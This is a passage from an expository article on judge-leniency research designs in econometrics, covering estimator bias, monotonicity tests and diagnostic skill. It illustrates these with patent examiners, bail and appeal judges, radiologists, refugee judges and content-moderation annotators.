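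Many researchers therefore discard a design when $F$ is below 10. Chyn and colleagues advise against this. They simulated 100 nearly identical judges with 100 defendants each. Among the samples that passed the cutoff, the 95 percent confidence intervals missed the true effect about half the time, instead of 5 percent. When judges barely differ, a sample passes mostly by chance, and the same chance variation distorts the estimate.

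A better remedy is to calculate a moderator's removal rate separately for each post, leaving that post out. If a moderator removed 4 posts out of 10, the rate for one of the removed posts is 3 out of 9. This way, a nasty post can't make its own moderator look strict. More than 90 percent of the studies that Chyn and colleagues surveyed use some version of this leave-one-out rate.

Comparing moderators within queues can bring the problem back. Suppose a researcher leaves the post out of the moderator's rate but not out of the queue average subtracted from it. Removing the post then raises the average and makes the moderator look relatively mild, so the bias usually runs the other way. In the simplest case, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues put this bias at

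$$-\frac{E[F]\,L}{(E[F]-1)K-L}$$

times the bias of two-stage least squares, where $L$ is the number of queues and $K$ is the number of moderators minus the number of queues. With 150 moderators in 50 queues and an expected $F$ of 3, this comes to −1. The supposed remedy would be exactly as wrong as the method it replaced, in the opposite direction.

The economist Michal Kolesár developed the unbiased jackknife estimator (UJIVE), which avoids both errors. For each post, it calculates the moderator's removal rate and the queue average without using the decision on that post, so the decision can't affect the measure of how strict its moderator is. UJIVE still works when $F$ is small, but its confidence intervals will be very wide if the moderators hardly differ.

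### What a first patent does for a startup

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tried these methods on data from *What Is a Patent Worth?*, a 2020 study by Farre-Mensa, Hegde and Ljungqvist of whether winning a first patent makes a startup more inventive. Simply comparing startups that won a patent with those that didn't could mislead, because startups with better scientists may both win more patents and invent more later. The reanalysis covers 32,514 first-time applications, of which examiners approved 65 percent, and compares examiners within the same art unit and year.

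The balance tests looked at eight characteristics of the startups and their applications. Only one showed a statistically significant imbalance at the 5 percent level, and none did at the 1 percent level. Lenient examiners did not, for example, get startups with noticeably more venture capital funding. The most direct evidence of an invention's merit is what foreign patent offices decided, but the tests using those decisions were weak. Only 3,287 of the applications had a European decision and 1,206 a Japanese one. The European estimate was close to zero, but its standard error was 21 percentage points, so the test could have missed a large imbalance.

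The table gives the estimated effect of approval in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Startup's later record | Ordinary comparison | Two-stage least squares | UJIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files another application | 23.4 (0.6) | 23.2 (1.6) | 17.3 (5.5) |
| Wins another patent | 22.3 (0.5) | 24.0 (1.4) | 25.9 (5.0) |
| Has a later patent cited | 16.4 (0.5) | 17.3 (1.4) | 18.3 (4.9) |

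A first patent made startups more likely to do all three, and it also increased the number of later applications, patents and citations. The two-stage least squares estimate falls between the ordinary comparison and the UJIVE estimate each time, as expected in theory. However, the ordinary comparison and the UJIVE estimate never differ by much more than one UJIVE standard error, so we can't firmly conclude from these data that the ordinary comparison was biased.

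The two methods differ much more clearly in precision. The standard errors from two-stage least squares are three to four times smaller than those from UJIVE, because the overfitting that biases the estimate also makes it look more precise than it is. For filing another application, the conventional 95 percent interval runs from about 20 to 26 points, while UJIVE's runs from about 7 to 28. UJIVE's estimate of 17 points lies outside the conventional interval.

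Researchers can also describe the cases the estimate applies to. In the moderation example, suppose 100 of the strict moderator's 400 removals contain a slur, as do 70 of the mild moderator's 250. Then 30 of the 150 extra removals, or 20 percent, contain a slur, although researchers can't identify which posts those 150 are. A similar calculation for the patents found that the applications whose outcome depended on the examiner mostly resembled the rest. The European office had approved 20 percent of them, compared with 37 percent of all applications, but that difference could be due to chance.

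A more serious objection is that applications may not reach examiners at random. Righi and Simcoe (2018), in *Patent Examiner Specialization*, studied 2.7 million applications and found that two with similar titles and abstracts were more likely to go to the same examiner, even within a narrow technology subclass. More specialized examiners also granted fewer patents. A startup with a strict examiner may therefore be working on a somewhat different technology, and startups in that technology may file fewer patents for reasons unrelated to the examiner. Righi and Simcoe found no sign that supervisors sent the most important or broadest applications to particular examiners, which removes the most obvious worry. Still, they concluded that random matching is not a general-purpose tool for studying the patent system. The one significant imbalance in the reanalysis was in a broad technology group,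 which fits their argument, though it was only 4 points.

The second condition may not hold either. Examiners decide how fast an application moves, and a quick answer may help a startup even if the answer is no. If lenient examiners are also faster, the estimate combines the effect of the patent with the effect of speed. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest testing for this by using months under review as the outcome. Examiners also decide how far to narrow the claims, which define what the patent covers, and Righi and Simcoe found that specialized examiners narrow them more.

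### Bail and conviction in Miami-Dade

Chyn and colleagues used weekend bail hearings in Miami-Dade to test whether releasing defendants before trial changes their chance of conviction. About a third of the 91,282 defendants went free within three days of the hearing. Courts eventually convicted 41 percent of them, compared with 67 percent of those who stayed in jail. But judges may release people when the case against them is weaker.

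When Chyn and colleagues calculated a judge's release rate for a given defendant, they left out everyone in that defendant's shift, not just the defendant. One judge hears everyone in a shift, and those defendants may resemble each other in ways the court records don't show, for example if police concentrated on one neighborhood that Saturday. Including the other defendants would then bring some of the same bias into the judge's measured release rate.

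| Method | Effect of release on the chance of conviction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | −23.2 points |
| Two-stage least squares | −27.1 points |
| UJIVE, leaving out one defendant | −29.3 points |
| Leaving out the whole shift | −43.1 points |

The last estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval from −83 to −3 points, so even with 91,282 cases, release might prevent most convictions or hardly any. When cases arrive in batches, precision depends more on the number of batches than on the number of cases.

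The defendants whose release depended on the judge faced less serious charges than average. Only 5 percent had a violent charge, compared with 21 percent of all defendants. Nearly everyone in this group would have been convicted if they had stayed in jail. Chyn and colleagues suggest that many people in jail on a minor charge plead guilty to get out. Misdemeanor cases took 49 days to resolve when the defendant was in jail and 152 days when the defendant was free, which fits this explanation.

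However, the design failed a test. Judges who released defendants at similar rates had conviction rates that differed by more than chance would explain, so either the judges affected convictions in some way other than release, or monotonicity failed, or both. For instance, a bail judge might also decide who gets a public defender, and Chyn and colleagues had no data on such decisions. They instead relied on weaker versions of the two assumptions, one of which they could not check. The explanation about guilty pleas makes the direction of the effect believable, but the 43-point estimate could easily be far off.

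### What else strict moderators do

Content moderators can affect authors in many ways besides removing a post. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) describe a system on Facebook in which an author whose comment is deleted also gets a warning, and possibly a further sanction based on past violations. If every deletion brings the same consequences whoever makes it, the second condition can still hold, and the estimate measures the combined effect of the deletion and those consequences. The condition fails when moderators choose the additional consequences themselves.

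Suppose the strict moderator in the invented example writes a short explanation to all 400 authors whose posts came down, and the mild one never does. Suppose also that removal has no effect, but an explanation makes an author 7.5 points less likely to break the rules again. The explanations then prevent 30 repeat offenses, and the rates are 17 and 20 percent, as before. The formula again gives −0.20, and the platform concludes that removal works. It might then tell the mild moderator to remove more posts, which would achieve nothing, when it should have asked for explanations. The error of 20 points is larger than the explanation's real effect of 7.5 points because 400 authors received an explanation, while the formula divides by only the 150 extra removals.

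Speed could have a similar effect. If the strict moderator acts within minutes and the mild one after a day, people whose posts go to the strict moderator have less time to receive angry replies and answer them. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues note that human response times vary enough that earlier researchers used the variation to study moderation.

An author suspended for a month can't break the rules on the platform that month, so a moderator who suspends more people will have fewer repeat offenders even if nobody's behavior improves. But if the same moderator also reviews the author's next post, a strict moderator will find more violations in it, which will make removal look less effective than it is. A platform could avoid this second error by having someone else assess the later posts without knowing who handled the first one.

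Reddit data suggest that how a post is removed may affect what its author does next. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) tracked users after 11.8 million moderation events and estimated each user's probability of "self-censorship" from how sharply their posting fell. Compared with notices from a bot, this probability was 8.5 points higher after notices from a shared moderator-team account and 7.2 points higher after notices from a moderator's personal account. Longer notices were associated with more repeat violations. These findings are correlational, because notices were not assigned at random and bots may handle different posts even within one category of violation. But if even part of the difference is causal, a moderator's style can change how users respond without changing which posts are removed.

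Explanations can also affect people they weren't addressed to. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, found that people who saw explanations addressed to others became more active on two large Reddit forums. If both moderators work on the same forum, the strict one's public explanations will also reach people whose posts the mild one reviews, so the difference between the two groups won't measure the full effect of being assigned to one moderator or the other.

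Chyn and colleagues show that the estimate still holds when adjudicators affect the outcome in other ways, as long as those effects are uncorrelated with how often they make the decision in question. With many moderators, a platform could check this from its logs by comparing each moderator's removal rate with how often they write explanations, how quickly they act and how often they suspend people. If strict moderators also suspend more, the platform could estimate the effects of removal and suspension together, but the usual method requires assuming that each penalty affects all authors equally, or making strong assumptions about how moderators choose between penalties. The logs also may not record everything that matters, such as whether a moderator's private messages are polite.

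## Several judges on one case

Monotonicity is the assumption that a stricter adjudicator is at least as strict in every case. In effect, it means that all adjudicators rank the cases in the same order of seriousness and differ only in their thresholds. The bail model of Chyn and colleagues meets this condition if all judges agree on the probability $q$ for each defendant. Monotonicity can fail if judges worry about different crimes, or if some read the evidence more accurately than others.

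Leniency designs have relied on monotonicity because researchers see only each adjudicator's totals. Suppose the mild moderator in the invented example also removed some posts that the strict one would leave up. Those removals would improve the mild moderator's record, and in the comparison that improvement would count as evidence against removal.

### Strict on violence, mild on sex

Suppose two annotators, A and B, label posts on a platform that removes whatever they flag. Half the posts are violent and half are sexual, and each post goes to A or B at random.

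| | A flags | B flags |
|---|---|---|
| Violent posts | 60% | 30% |
| Sexual posts | 10% | 30% |
| All posts | 35% | 30% |

A is stricter overall but more lenient on sexual content. Based on the overall rates alone, the judges could disagree on as few as 5 percent of posts, but the rates by topic show that they disagree on at least 25 percent.

Whether A or B looks stricter also depends on the mix of posts. If 40 percent of the posts were violent, both would flag 30 percent overall. If fewer were violent, A would look more lenient than B, even though A's judgment of each post hadn't changed.

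Now suppose that removal makes the authors of violent posts 10 percentage points less likely to break the rules again, and the authors of sexual posts 30 points less likely. Removal therefore helps with both kinds of post. Compared with B, A removes more violent posts (an extra 15 percent of all posts), which lowers repeat offending by 1.5 points. A also removes fewer sexual posts (10 percent of all posts), which raises it by 3 points. A's authors end up reoffending 1.5 points more often than B's, and the usual formula gives

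$$\frac{0.015}{0.35-0.30}=+0.30.$$

A researcher would wrongly conclude that removal makes authors 30 points more likely to break the rules again. The formula gives this kind of wrong answer only when the order is reversed and removal also affects some authors differently from others.

### How often judges reverse their order

On an appeal panel, several judges vote on the same case, so any reversal is visible. *Monotonicity among Judges* (Sigstad, 2026) used such votes from the São Paulo Appeal Court, the Brazilian Superior Court and the US Supreme Court. Two smaller sets came from trials of public officials in São Paulo and from criminal appeals in Norway, where judges also decide questions of fact. Together they contain more than 2,900 cases, all with at least one dissent.

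Sigstad ranked the judges on each panel by how often they sided with the prosecution, then looked for cases where a milder judge sided with the prosecution and a stricter one did not. This happened in 35 percent of the São Paulo appeals, 42 percent of the US Supreme Court cases and 49 percent of the Brazilian Superior Court cases, although there were only 76 Superior Court cases.

These figures are high partly because panels are large. Nine justices form 36 pairs, and a case counts if just one pair is reversed. Within a pair, the usually milder judge was the stricter one in 10 to 20 percent of disagreements, depending on the court. Unanimous cases can't contain a reversal, so the share among all cases is even lower.

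Different attitudes to particular crimes, like A's and B's to violence and sex, don't seem to explain most of the reversals. Sigstad also ranked São Paulo judges separately for each crime. For eight of the ten most common crimes, the judge who was usually milder on that crime was still the stricter one in 13 to 18 percent of disagreements. Sorting labels by harm type would therefore reveal how A and B differ, but it could easily miss a difference between two annotators who disagree about which threats are jokes.

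### Why the estimates mostly survive

Leniency designs can work under a weaker condition called average monotonicity. It requires only that, in each case, the adjudicators who would choose the strict outcome are stricter on average than those who would choose the mild one.

In one São Paulo courtroom, the five judges sided with the prosecution in 42, 59, 71, 73 and 83 percent of cases. Suppose the judges at 59, 73 and 83 percent vote for the prosecution in some case and the other two vote for the defendant. Monotonicity fails because the judge at 59 percent voted for the prosecution while the judge at 71 percent, who is usually stricter, did not. But average monotonicity holds, because the three judges who voted for the prosecution have an average rate of 72 percent, against 57 percent for the other two. Average monotonicity would fail if only the judges at 42 and 59 percent voted for the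 prosecution.

Write $p_j$ for judge $j$'s overall rate, and let $s_j$ be 1 if judge $j$ would choose the strict outcome in a given case and 0 otherwise. The weight of that case in the estimate is then

$$w=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p_j,s_j)}{\operatorname{Var}(p_j)}.$$

If $w$ is negative, the effect in that case enters the estimate with the wrong sign. The weights average 1 over all cases. With A and B, violent posts contributed +3 to that average and sexual posts −2, which is why the estimate was so wrong.

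Sigstad found negative weights in only 11 percent of the São Paulo appeals, 9 percent of the Brazilian Superior Court cases and 4 percent of the US Supreme Court cases. These weights were also small, adding up to 0.09, 0.06 and 0.01 respectively in absolute value. Suppose a decision has an effect of 30 points in ordinary cases and 60 points in the cases with negative weights. With weights like São Paulo's, the estimate would be about 27 points instead of 30.

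More annotators help, particularly if they differ a lot. Suppose annotators C and D join A and B, and each of the four gets a quarter of the posts. C flags 80 percent of violent posts and 60 percent of sexual posts, while D flags 10 percent of violent posts and no sexual posts. A and B still reverse their order on sexual posts, but the difference between C and D now mostly determines the estimate. With the same effects of removal as before, the estimate changes from +30 to −19 points, which lies between the true effects of −10 and −30.

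Statistical tools that rely on random assignment are less accurate for a small team whose members flag at similar rates than Sigstad suggests in BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026). That summary for general readers calls the tools "still highly accurate". For pairs of São Paulo judges whose rates had a standard deviation of 5 to 10 points, the negative weights came to 0.83, compared with 0.05 for groups of five with a standard deviation of 15 to 20 points.

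Average monotonicity can also fail in theory. Mungan (2026) shows in *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* that judges who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule will violate it if the signals they receive are symmetric and they hold no strong presumptions. The panel votes suggest that appeal courts are far from meeting these conditions, but we can't infer from them whether the same is true of annotators.

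### Testing with one judge per case

Without panels, researchers can still look for patterns that monotonicity rules out. The simplest check is whether the judge who is stricter overall is also at least as strict on each type of case. A and B would fail this check if researchers split their posts by harm type.

Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie (2023), in *Judging Judge Fixed Effects*, use outcomes to test monotonicity and the exclusion restriction together. If both assumptions hold, moderators with the same removal rate should have the same share of repeat offenders, and moderators whose removal rates differ by 5 points should have shares that differ by at most 5 points. The bail judges in Miami-Dade failed a test of this kind. Although the estimate has the wrong sign, A and B would pass even with unlimited data, because their removal rates differ by 5 points and their shares of repeat offenders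 by only 1.5.

Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design*, look at combinations of decision and outcome instead. Suppose that 20 percent of authors reoffend after a violent post that stays up, and 60 percent after a sexual one. Removal cuts these rates to 10 and 30 percent. If A and B each receive 1,000 posts, the expected counts are:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
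| Removed, author reoffends | 45 | 60 |
| Removed, author does not | 305 | 240 |
| Left up, author reoffends | 310 | 280 |
| Left up, author does not | 340 | 420 |

Under monotonicity, A would remove everything B would remove and a bit more, so A's removals should include at least as many reoffenders as B's. Instead, A's include 45 and B's include 60. With 1,000 posts each, chance could easily produce that gap, so detecting the violation reliably would take a few thousand posts from each annotator.

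The test is "sharp", meaning it uses all the information in the data that could refute the assumptions. Coulibaly and colleagues applied it to existing data on judges and rejected the design for robbery, drug selling and drug possession. As in Miami-Dade, a rejection does not show which assumption failed. *Judicial Errors* rejects monotonicity itself in Canada's refugee appeals, where some applicants get a second decision.

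Passing a test is weak evidence that monotonicity holds. Sigstad ran the older tests on the panel votes as if each vote were a separate case. In both São Paulo and the US Supreme Court, judges who were strict on one type of case also tended to be strict on the others. Among nine justices who often sat together, 13 of 40 comparisons within types of case went in the wrong direction, but too weakly to reject monotonicity. Frandsen and colleagues' test, run panel by panel, also did not reject it, even though Sigstad had invented outcomes that made reversals as damaging as possible. The test did reject monotonicity when Sigstad pooled the panels, but the pooled version needs an extra assumption that can't hold in these courts. Sigstad did not run the sharp test, which might have done better because it found more violations than the older tests in Coulibaly and colleagues' simulations.

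### Predicting what a new rule would do

Researchers don't need to assume monotonicity to study what would happen if adjudicators became more lenient. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2026) calculate the best and worst results of a new policy that are consistent with the data.

The policy's effect depends on how the platform carries it out. In the example, 35.5 percent of A's authors reoffend and 34 percent of B's. If the platform gives all posts to B, it can expect 34 percent of authors to reoffend, because B has already handled a random sample of the posts. If it instead tells A to flag only 30 percent of posts, as B does, the share of repeat offenders among A's authors rises. It reaches 36 percent if A stops removing some of the violent posts, and 37 percent if A stops removing the sexual ones.

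Kolesár and colleagues found a similar contrast among Massachusetts prosecutors who decide whether to pursue minor charges. Their results suggest that giving every case to the most lenient tenth would reduce crime. But to conclude that crime would also fall if the other prosecutors had to drop charges as often as that tenth, they needed strong assumptions about how far prosecutors agree, or limits on how much the effects vary from case to case. For bail in New York, they used Sigstad's panels to set a plausible limit on disagreement. Without such a limit, the data could not show how the additional people released under a quota would behave, since strict judges might choose people whom no judge currently releases.

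Monotonicity would not narrow the range of possible results for some policies, such as releasing everyone before trial. The same is true of any policy where one of the two outcomes is known in advance. For example, a defendant in jail can't miss a court date, and a removed post can't collect more user reports. In those situations, learning how often adjudicators would disagree about the same case is more useful than arguing about monotonicity.

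### Giving annotators the same items

A developer can measure that disagreement directly by giving A and B some of the same items. Suppose both label the same 200 posts, 100 violent and 100 sexual. A flags 70 in total and B flags 60. If they disagree on as few posts as their rates allow, A alone flags 30 of the violent posts and B alone flags 20 of the sexual ones. These 200 posts are enough to show that B, usually the milder annotator, is the stricter one in 20 of the 50 disagreements, or 40 percent. That is twice the highest rate in Sigstad's courts.

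A single leniency score would show only that A is 5 points stricter than B. If the developer corrected for this by discounting some of A's flags in every category, A's labels on sexual content would become even more lenient, and a safety filter trained on them would let more sexual content through. Separate scores for violence and sex would avoid this mistake. But if annotators resemble São Paulo's judges, the stricter annotator on some items will be the more lenient one on others, even within a harm type. Some of these reversals will be slips, and the developer can estimate how many by showing annotators a few items twice.

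The rates from courts may not carry over to annotators, who will probably disagree more often because they usually label alone, while panel judges deliberate. In São Paulo, one judge votes first and the others mostly follow. Judges on the same panel disagree in only 0.6 percent of cases, but the first votes imply that two judges deciding separately would disagree in at least 7 percent.

It is less clear that a larger share of their disagreements would be reversals. Sigstad compared first votes with panel votes, using only the disagreements that show up as differences in judges' rates between types of case. Reversals made up at least 3.9 percent of these disagreements in first votes and at least 3.3 percent in panel votes, so deliberation seems to reduce reversals and other disagreements by about the same proportion. However, this method misses most reversals, since the direct count on panels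 was several times higher.

An experiment with Polish prosecutors would be a closer match to annotation. *Testing Identifying Assumptions in Examiner IV Designs* (Sigstad, Uhl and Šoltés, 2026) is a registered plan to have up to 250 prosecutors recommend sentences for written cases without consulting each other. Each prosecutor in the main analysis reads either four shoplifting cases or a mixture of four, such as fraud, drugs, shoplifting and breaking a driving ban. If reversals are about as common among the shoplifting cases as in the mixture, differing attitudes to different crimes can't be the main cause. The registration contains no results, and data collection was due to end in July 2026.

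## Telling strictness from skill

When a strict annotator passes an item that a milder colleague flags, the two may care about different harms, or one of them may have misread it. Flag rates can't show which explanation is right, because they depend on both how well an annotator reads an item and the threshold the annotator uses for flagging it. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, call these two steps evaluation and selection.

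### Two annotators with the same flag rate

Suppose two new annotators, A and B, label the same 1,000 items, of which 200 are harmful. A catches 90 percent of the harmful items and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. B catches 70 percent and wrongly flags 10 percent.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items flagged | 180 | 140 |
| Safe items flagged | 40 | 80 |
| All items flagged | 220 | 220 |
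| Harmful items missed | 20 | 60 |

Both have a flag rate of 22 percent, yet B misses three times as many harmful items and raises twice as many false alarms.

The share of harmful items that an annotator flags is the true positive rate (TPR), and the share of safe items is the false positive rate (FPR). If $S$ is the share of items that are harmful, the flag rate is

$$P = S\cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-S)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}.$$

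Many pairs of rates give the same $P$. Someone who flagged 22 percent of the items without reading them would also flag about 220 and miss 156 of the harmful ones.

If annotator A became stricter, A would catch more harmful items and also flag more safe ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of harmful items caught against the share of safe items flagged, for every place an annotator could draw the line between safe and harmful. To reach a higher curve, the annotator has to get better at telling harmful items from safe ones.

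A is more skilled than B in the sense that A could reproduce B's record by making random errors, while B couldn't reproduce A's that way. If A moved about 50 of the 220 flags, chosen at random, to other randomly chosen items, A would end up with about 140 harmful items and 80 safe ones flagged. Chan and colleagues define skill this way, and point out that some pairs of annotators can't be ranked, because one may be better at recognizing harmful items and the other at clearing safe ones.

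*Development and validation of a high-resolution T2WI-based radiomic signature*, a study of rectal cancer scans, provides a real counterpart to A and B. Three radiologists judged the same 604 lymph nodes, 306 of which laboratory tests had found malignant. The senior radiologist called fewer nodes malignant than the junior one (135 versus 159), but caught more of the malignant nodes (120 versus 112) and raised fewer false alarms (15 versus 47).

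The third radiologist, whose experience was in between, called 254 nodes malignant, catching 169 with 85 false alarms. This radiologist seems stricter than the senior one, but the extra catches came with many false alarms. The senior radiologist would have had almost the same record, with about 166 caught and 86 false alarms, by also flagging a random quarter of the nodes they thought benign.

### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

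Usually there is no laboratory test for every case. Chan and colleagues worked without one, using 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. After exclusions, such as patients with another X-ray in the previous 30 days, they had 4,663,840 cases and 3,199 radiologists. Hospitals typically assign an X-ray to whoever is on call, so which radiologist a patient gets at a given place and time is largely chance.

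Radiologists and treating physicians jointly decided whether to diagnose pneumonia, and a diagnosis nearly always meant antibiotics. A radiologist's diagnosis rate therefore measures the radiologist's influence on a shared decision. Chan and colleagues counted a miss when a patient who was not initially diagnosed received a diagnosis between 12 hours and 10 days later. A radiologist's miss rate is the share of all their patients who were missed.

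Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9 to 12.3 percent. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed pneumonia from 0.2 to 1.8 percent. Both ranges account for X-rays unrelated to pneumonia, such as those for broken ribs, and for pneumonia that began after the visit.

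If all radiologists were equally skilled, those who diagnosed more would miss less. An extra diagnosis can prevent one miss at most, and it can't create one. So for any two radiologists $j$ and $k$ with miss rates $M$ and different diagnosis rates $P$,

$$-1 \le \frac{M_j-M_k}{P_j-P_k} \le 0.$$

The actual slope was +0.29, with a standard error of 0.03. For every 100 additional patients they diagnosed, radiologists with higher diagnosis rates also sent about 29 more home with undiagnosed pneumonia. Even among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, miss rates differed by 0.7 percentage points between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

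The slope might instead arise because some radiologists got sicker patients. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill*, a summary for general readers, notes that such a radiologist would both diagnose more and miss more without being any less skilled. Chan and colleagues checked 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders, including temperature, blood pressure and earlier illnesses. These strongly predicted who had pneumonia but only weakly predicted which radiologist a patient got. In 44 hospital groups where patients' ages were evenly spread across radiologists, the other characteristics were close to even too, and the slope was slightly steeper, at 0.34. Sorting could still explain the slope if it depended on something that none of the 77 characteristics captured, but that seems unlikely.

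Using a leniency design here would mean interpreting the slope as a causal effect, which would wrongly imply that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients 29 percentage points more likely to come back with untreated pneumonia. The data nevertheless passed the usual checks for monotonicity.

### Why a weaker reader may flag more

Chan and colleagues explain the pattern by how much worse radiologists consider a miss than a false alarm. In their model, each radiologist receives a signal correlated with the patient's true condition. The correlation averages 0.85 and ranges from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist treats a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm. Under the cutoff rule from the bail model, that radiologist should diagnose anyone with more than a 13 percent chance of pneumonia. A clinician interviewed for *Pneumonia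 diagnosis performance in the emergency department* described often treating patients "to cover in case it is pneumonia".

When the cutoff for flagging is low, annotators who are bad at recognizing harmful items flag a lot. Suppose a labeling team considers a miss seven times as bad as a false alarm, so its members should flag anything with more than a one-in-eight chance of being harmful. A batch has 200 items, 25 of them harmful. An expert recognizes all 25 and flags nothing else. A novice can only sort the batch into 100 suspicious-looking items, of which 20 are harmful, and 100 innocent-looking ones, of which 5 are. The novice flags every suspicious-looking item, because each has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, and passes the rest, which each have a 5 percent chance. The novice has flagged four times as many items as the expert and still missed five harmful items.

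Suppose a manager notices the gap and tells the novice to flag 25 items, like the expert. The novice can't tell the suspicious items apart, so they pick 25 of them at random and catch 5 harmful ones on average. False alarms fall from 80 to 20, but misses rise from 5 to 20. If each miss counts as seven false alarms, the weighted error total rises from 115 to 160, so the team's labels are worse even though its flag rates are now identical.

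If a miss were only twice as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff would be one in three, and the novice would flag nothing and look lenient. An unusually low flag rate can therefore also be a sign of weak reading. Patent examiners may be an example. *The Patent Lottery* cites research by Frakes and Wasserman, who found that after a promotion, examiners have less time per application and grant more patents, and that the extra patents are of below-average quality. An examiner needs a reason to refuse an application, and finding one takes time, so some of the leniency of veteran examiners may come from haste rather than a lower standard.

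If all the radiologists had average skill, the variation in their diagnosis rates would shrink by 39 percent and the variation in their miss rates by 78 percent. If they instead all weighed the two kinds of error the same way, the variation in diagnosis rates would shrink by 29 percent, and the variation in miss rates would hardly change.

Chan and colleagues also simulated several policies. The table shows the results on a scale where 0 is the situation at the time and 100 is a world without errors, with standard errors in parentheses.

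| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Same diagnosis rate for everyone | −0.2 (1.5) |
| Best cutoff for each radiologist's skill | 0.4 (2.0) |
| Weakest quarter raised to the 25th percentile of skill | 5.9 (1.6) |
| Weaker half raised to the median | 14.4 (2.7) |
| Two radiologists' readings combined | 34.8 (2.4) |

Under equal rates, false alarms would fall from 127 to 123 for every 100 patients with pneumonia, and misses would rise from 19.4 to 20. Microeconomic Insights states that a fixed threshold would make outcomes worse, but the estimate of −0.2, with a standard error of 1.5, is too uncertain to support that. The simulation does support the claim that equal rates would help little and better reading would help a lot. The last row is an upper limit because it assumes that two radiologists at the same hospital make unrelated mistakes.

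"Skill" in this model covers more than talent. It may include effort, since the more skilled radiologists spent longer on their reports, though the reports were shorter. They also tended to be older and to read more chest X-rays. But seniority doesn't reliably indicate skill. In *Can clinicians identify community-acquired pneumonia on ultralow-dose CT?*, ten clinicians read the same 128 scans after a training course, and the junior ones did slightly better than the consultants, though the difference could be due to chance. Individual clinicians caught 62 to 94 percent of the pneumonia cases and wrongly flagged 11 to 70 percent of the others.

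The measured preferences can also reflect how skilled radiologists think they are. A radiologist who overrates their own skill may diagnose too few patients with pneumonia, and will then look in the data like someone who doesn't much mind missing it.

### A second judge as the check

Untreated pneumonia usually shows itself within days, whereas nothing comparable happens to a refugee whose good case a judge has turned down. In *Judicial Errors*, the study of Canadian refugee appeals, Norris used a second judge's opinion in place of a later diagnosis. Write $r_i$ for the strength of case $i$. Judge $j$ approves it for a full hearing if

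$$r_i > \gamma_j + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $\gamma_j$ is the judge's line and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the judge's misreading of that case. The more widely a judge's misreadings vary, the less consistent the judge.

Both rounds assign judges almost at random. In the first, judges take turns on duty, and each gets all the files that have piled up, unsorted. In the second, a computer program fits hearings into the judges' free slots. First-round judges approved 14 percent of the claimants, and 44 percent of those won their hearing.

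Among first-round judges who approved about 15 percent of cases, the share of approved cases that later won ranged from 38 to 48 percent, after an adjustment for who heard the case. These judges were similarly strict, but some were better at finding the strong cases.

Norris (2018), in *Three Essays in Applied Microeconomics*, estimates that two equally severe judges would disagree on 13 percent of claimants. Two judges who each approved 14 percent of claimants at random would disagree on 24 percent, so Norris places the judges roughly halfway between perfect consistency and chance. Across all pairs of judges, including those with different approval rates, disagreement averaged 23 percent, so making every judge equally severe would probably leave more than half of it in place. The 13 percent figure assumes that two judges' misreadings are unrelated. Without that assumption, the model gives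 only a lower bound of 3.6 percent.

Apparent misreadings could instead be differences of principle. Some judges may care more about whether the original hearing followed proper procedure, and others about the danger the claimant faces. If so, like-minded pairs of judges should agree unusually often. Norris found no such pairs and concluded that most of the errors were one-off misreadings. The test isn't conclusive, since there are many pairs and some shared few cases, but a coarser version that grouped judges by gender, language and appointing party gave the same result.

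More experienced judges were much more consistent. Equally severe judges would reject 74 percent of each other's approvals if all the judges were in their first year, 54 percent after one year, 45 percent after five and 30 percent after ten. Judges with less than five years' experience were also less consistent in busy months, while a heavy caseload had no visible effect on the others.

A reform of judicial appointments shows how much a comparison of approval rates can miss. From 1988, committees of legal experts could veto the government's candidates. Judges appointed after the reform approved about as many claimants as those appointed before it, but Norris's model implies that disagreement between equally severe judges would fall from 18 to 7 percent if the whole court consisted of judges appointed after the reform.

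If the whole court makes the same mistake, this method can't detect it, because the second judge will repeat it.

### Errors that surface and errors that stay hidden

A patient with missed pneumonia tends to come back. When a healthy patient gets antibiotics and feels better after a while, often nobody can tell any more whether there was ever any pneumonia. The truth therefore comes out only after a decision not to treat. In the Canadian court, only wrong approvals come to light. Norris estimates that if every claimant got a hearing, 19 percent would win instead of 6. That estimate comes from the model, but the record of one unusually lenient judge provides a partial check. This judge approved about two thirds of claimants, and about 18 percent of all the claimants the judge saw went on to win.

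Evidence about only one kind of error can be enough to compare two annotators. Suppose A and B each label 1,000 randomly assigned items and flag 220 of them. Of the items they passed, 20 of A's and 60 of B's later turn out to be harmful. Both batches should contain about the same number of harmful items, even if the developer doesn't know that number. Since B missed 40 more, B's flags should include about 40 fewer harmful items than A's, and so about 40 more false alarms.

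The developer does need to know $S$, the share of items that are harmful, to count each annotator's false alarms. These are the flags minus the harmful items caught, or $P-(S-M)$ as a share of all items, where $M$ is now the annotator's miss rate. Chan and colleagues' model estimates that 5.1 percent of patients have pneumonia, leaving aside X-rays taken for unrelated reasons. Without the full model, their data are consistent with anything from 1.5 to 7.4 percent.

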